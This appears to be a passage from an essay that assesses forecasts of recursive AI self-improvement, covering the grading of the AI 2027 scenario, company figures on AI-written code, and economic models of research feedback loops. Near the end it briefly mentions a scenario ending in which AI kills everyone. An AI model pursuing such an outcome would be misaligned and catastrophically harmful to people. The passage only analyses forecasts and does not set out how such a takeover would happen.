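The story has the automation of research beginning at the start of 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, it would begin in late 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. The project expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly from now on, which moves these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

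The grade depends on choices that the forecasters made after seeing the results. They averaged over categories because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the grade. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. A bigger problem, shown in the last two rows of the table, is that the same measurements are either exactly on schedule or a third too slow, depending on whether they are compared with the model or with the faulty graph that the public saw. To its credit, the project published both figures, but it could have avoided the ambiguity by registering a single curve in advance.

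The project also graded AI's effect on the speed of research as behind schedule. One of the graders explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of where AI stood in early 2025, rather than because it had improved slowly since then. The grader added that revenue had moved further ahead of the forecast after the grading.

Getting 65% is a decent result for forecasts that many people thought absurd, but it is weaker evidence for the feedback loop. AI was contributing little to research in 2025, so a model with no loop would have made nearly the same predictions for that year, and the likelihood ratio between the two models is close to 1. Some of the checkable forecasts, such as revenue, are also only loosely related to self-improvement.

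Other forecasters made similar mistakes in a survey about 2025. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%, and they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores. But it warns that people can expect the same scores and still disagree about when such AI will arrive, because some of them think the tests are a poor guide to real ability. A correct forecast that both sides made can't settle that disagreement, which was also true of the superforecasters who were asked about the danger from AI.

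The predictions for 2026 should be more revealing. AI 2027 predicts that AI will make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year, and a central run of its model gives an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks. The AI Futures Project doubts that even these results will show with much confidence whether an intelligence explosion will begin in 2027. Anthropic's forecast has an earlier deadline, with powerful AI expected by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates that forecast precisely enough to be proved wrong, gives it a probability of about 6%, and calls it unfortunate that Anthropic made no predictions for intermediate stages.

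### How strong is the loop now?

Measuring how much AI speeds up research would be a proper link test, and companies have begun to publish figures. The median respondent in Anthropic's survey of its technical staff said that AI doubled their coding productivity. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

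These figures are hard to convert into the f of Kwa's model. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a research project and AI doubles the speed of coding. The project then takes 80% as long, so research goes only 1.25 times as fast, and waiting for experiments could reduce the gain further. The share of code that AI writes may also overstate its share of the work, because AI may write the easiest lines or write more lines than a person would. The 26% figure is based partly on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

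Surveys also rely on people's impressions of their own speed, which can be wrong. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers took longer on tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025, and they overestimated how much the tools had helped. The tools have improved since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the result is still a good reason to distrust such impressions. The AI Futures Project says it badly wants better data on this. Some critics also see Anthropic's numbers as partly marketing.

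*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), by nine economists, is the most careful attempt to combine the pieces. It represents AI progress as a diagram of loops and estimates the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

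As an invented example, suppose that the return on research, λ/β in the earlier equation, is 1.2, which would be enough for an explosion if AI did all the research. At present people and chips supply much of the effort, so an AI that is 1% better might raise total effort by only 0.5%. Multiplying 0.5 by 1.2 gives 0.6, which is below 1, so the loop fades. If AI later does most of the work, the 0.5 can rise to 0.9 without any single dramatic improvement in AI, and the product is then 1.08, which is enough for the loop to sustain itself.

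Cunningham and colleagues find, by a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine researchers call their choice of parameters "very loose" and a first draft. They are least sure how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as AI becomes more capable, which is the link that matters most for an explosion. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they list further data for AI companies to release. They also say AI might become very good at the tests that AI researchers use without improving as much at other work.

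A more dramatic result comes from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other fields leads to infinite growth within six years. This doesn't contradict the other calculation. Davidson and his co-authors ask what would happen after full automation, and Cunningham and his co-authors ask how strong the loops are today, when people still do much of the work. (Basil Halperin is an author of both papers.)

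*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for the delay before a better AI makes researchers more productive, which includes training, testing and deploying it. A loop that raises capability by 10% each round would multiply it by about 140 in a year if each round took a week, but by only 1.1 if each round took a year. AI companies could measure this delay directly and publish it.

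### A fast curve with two endings

Better measurements could therefore narrow down how quickly AI will improve over the next few years, but they would help much less in predicting whether the result is a catastrophe. AI 2027 has one ending in which AI kills everyone and another in which people survive, depending on what governments and companies decide. Both endings share the same history of research progress until they diverge, so even a perfect match between the world and that history would not favor either ending, and the likelihood ratio between them would be 1.

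Speed can still affect the danger. If people need two years to find and fix a fault in how AI systems behave, they are more likely to fix it in time when the step from automated research to superintelligence takes five years than when it takes six months. But estimating how much the extra time helps requires knowing how long such faults take to fix, and the AI Futures Model has no equation for that.
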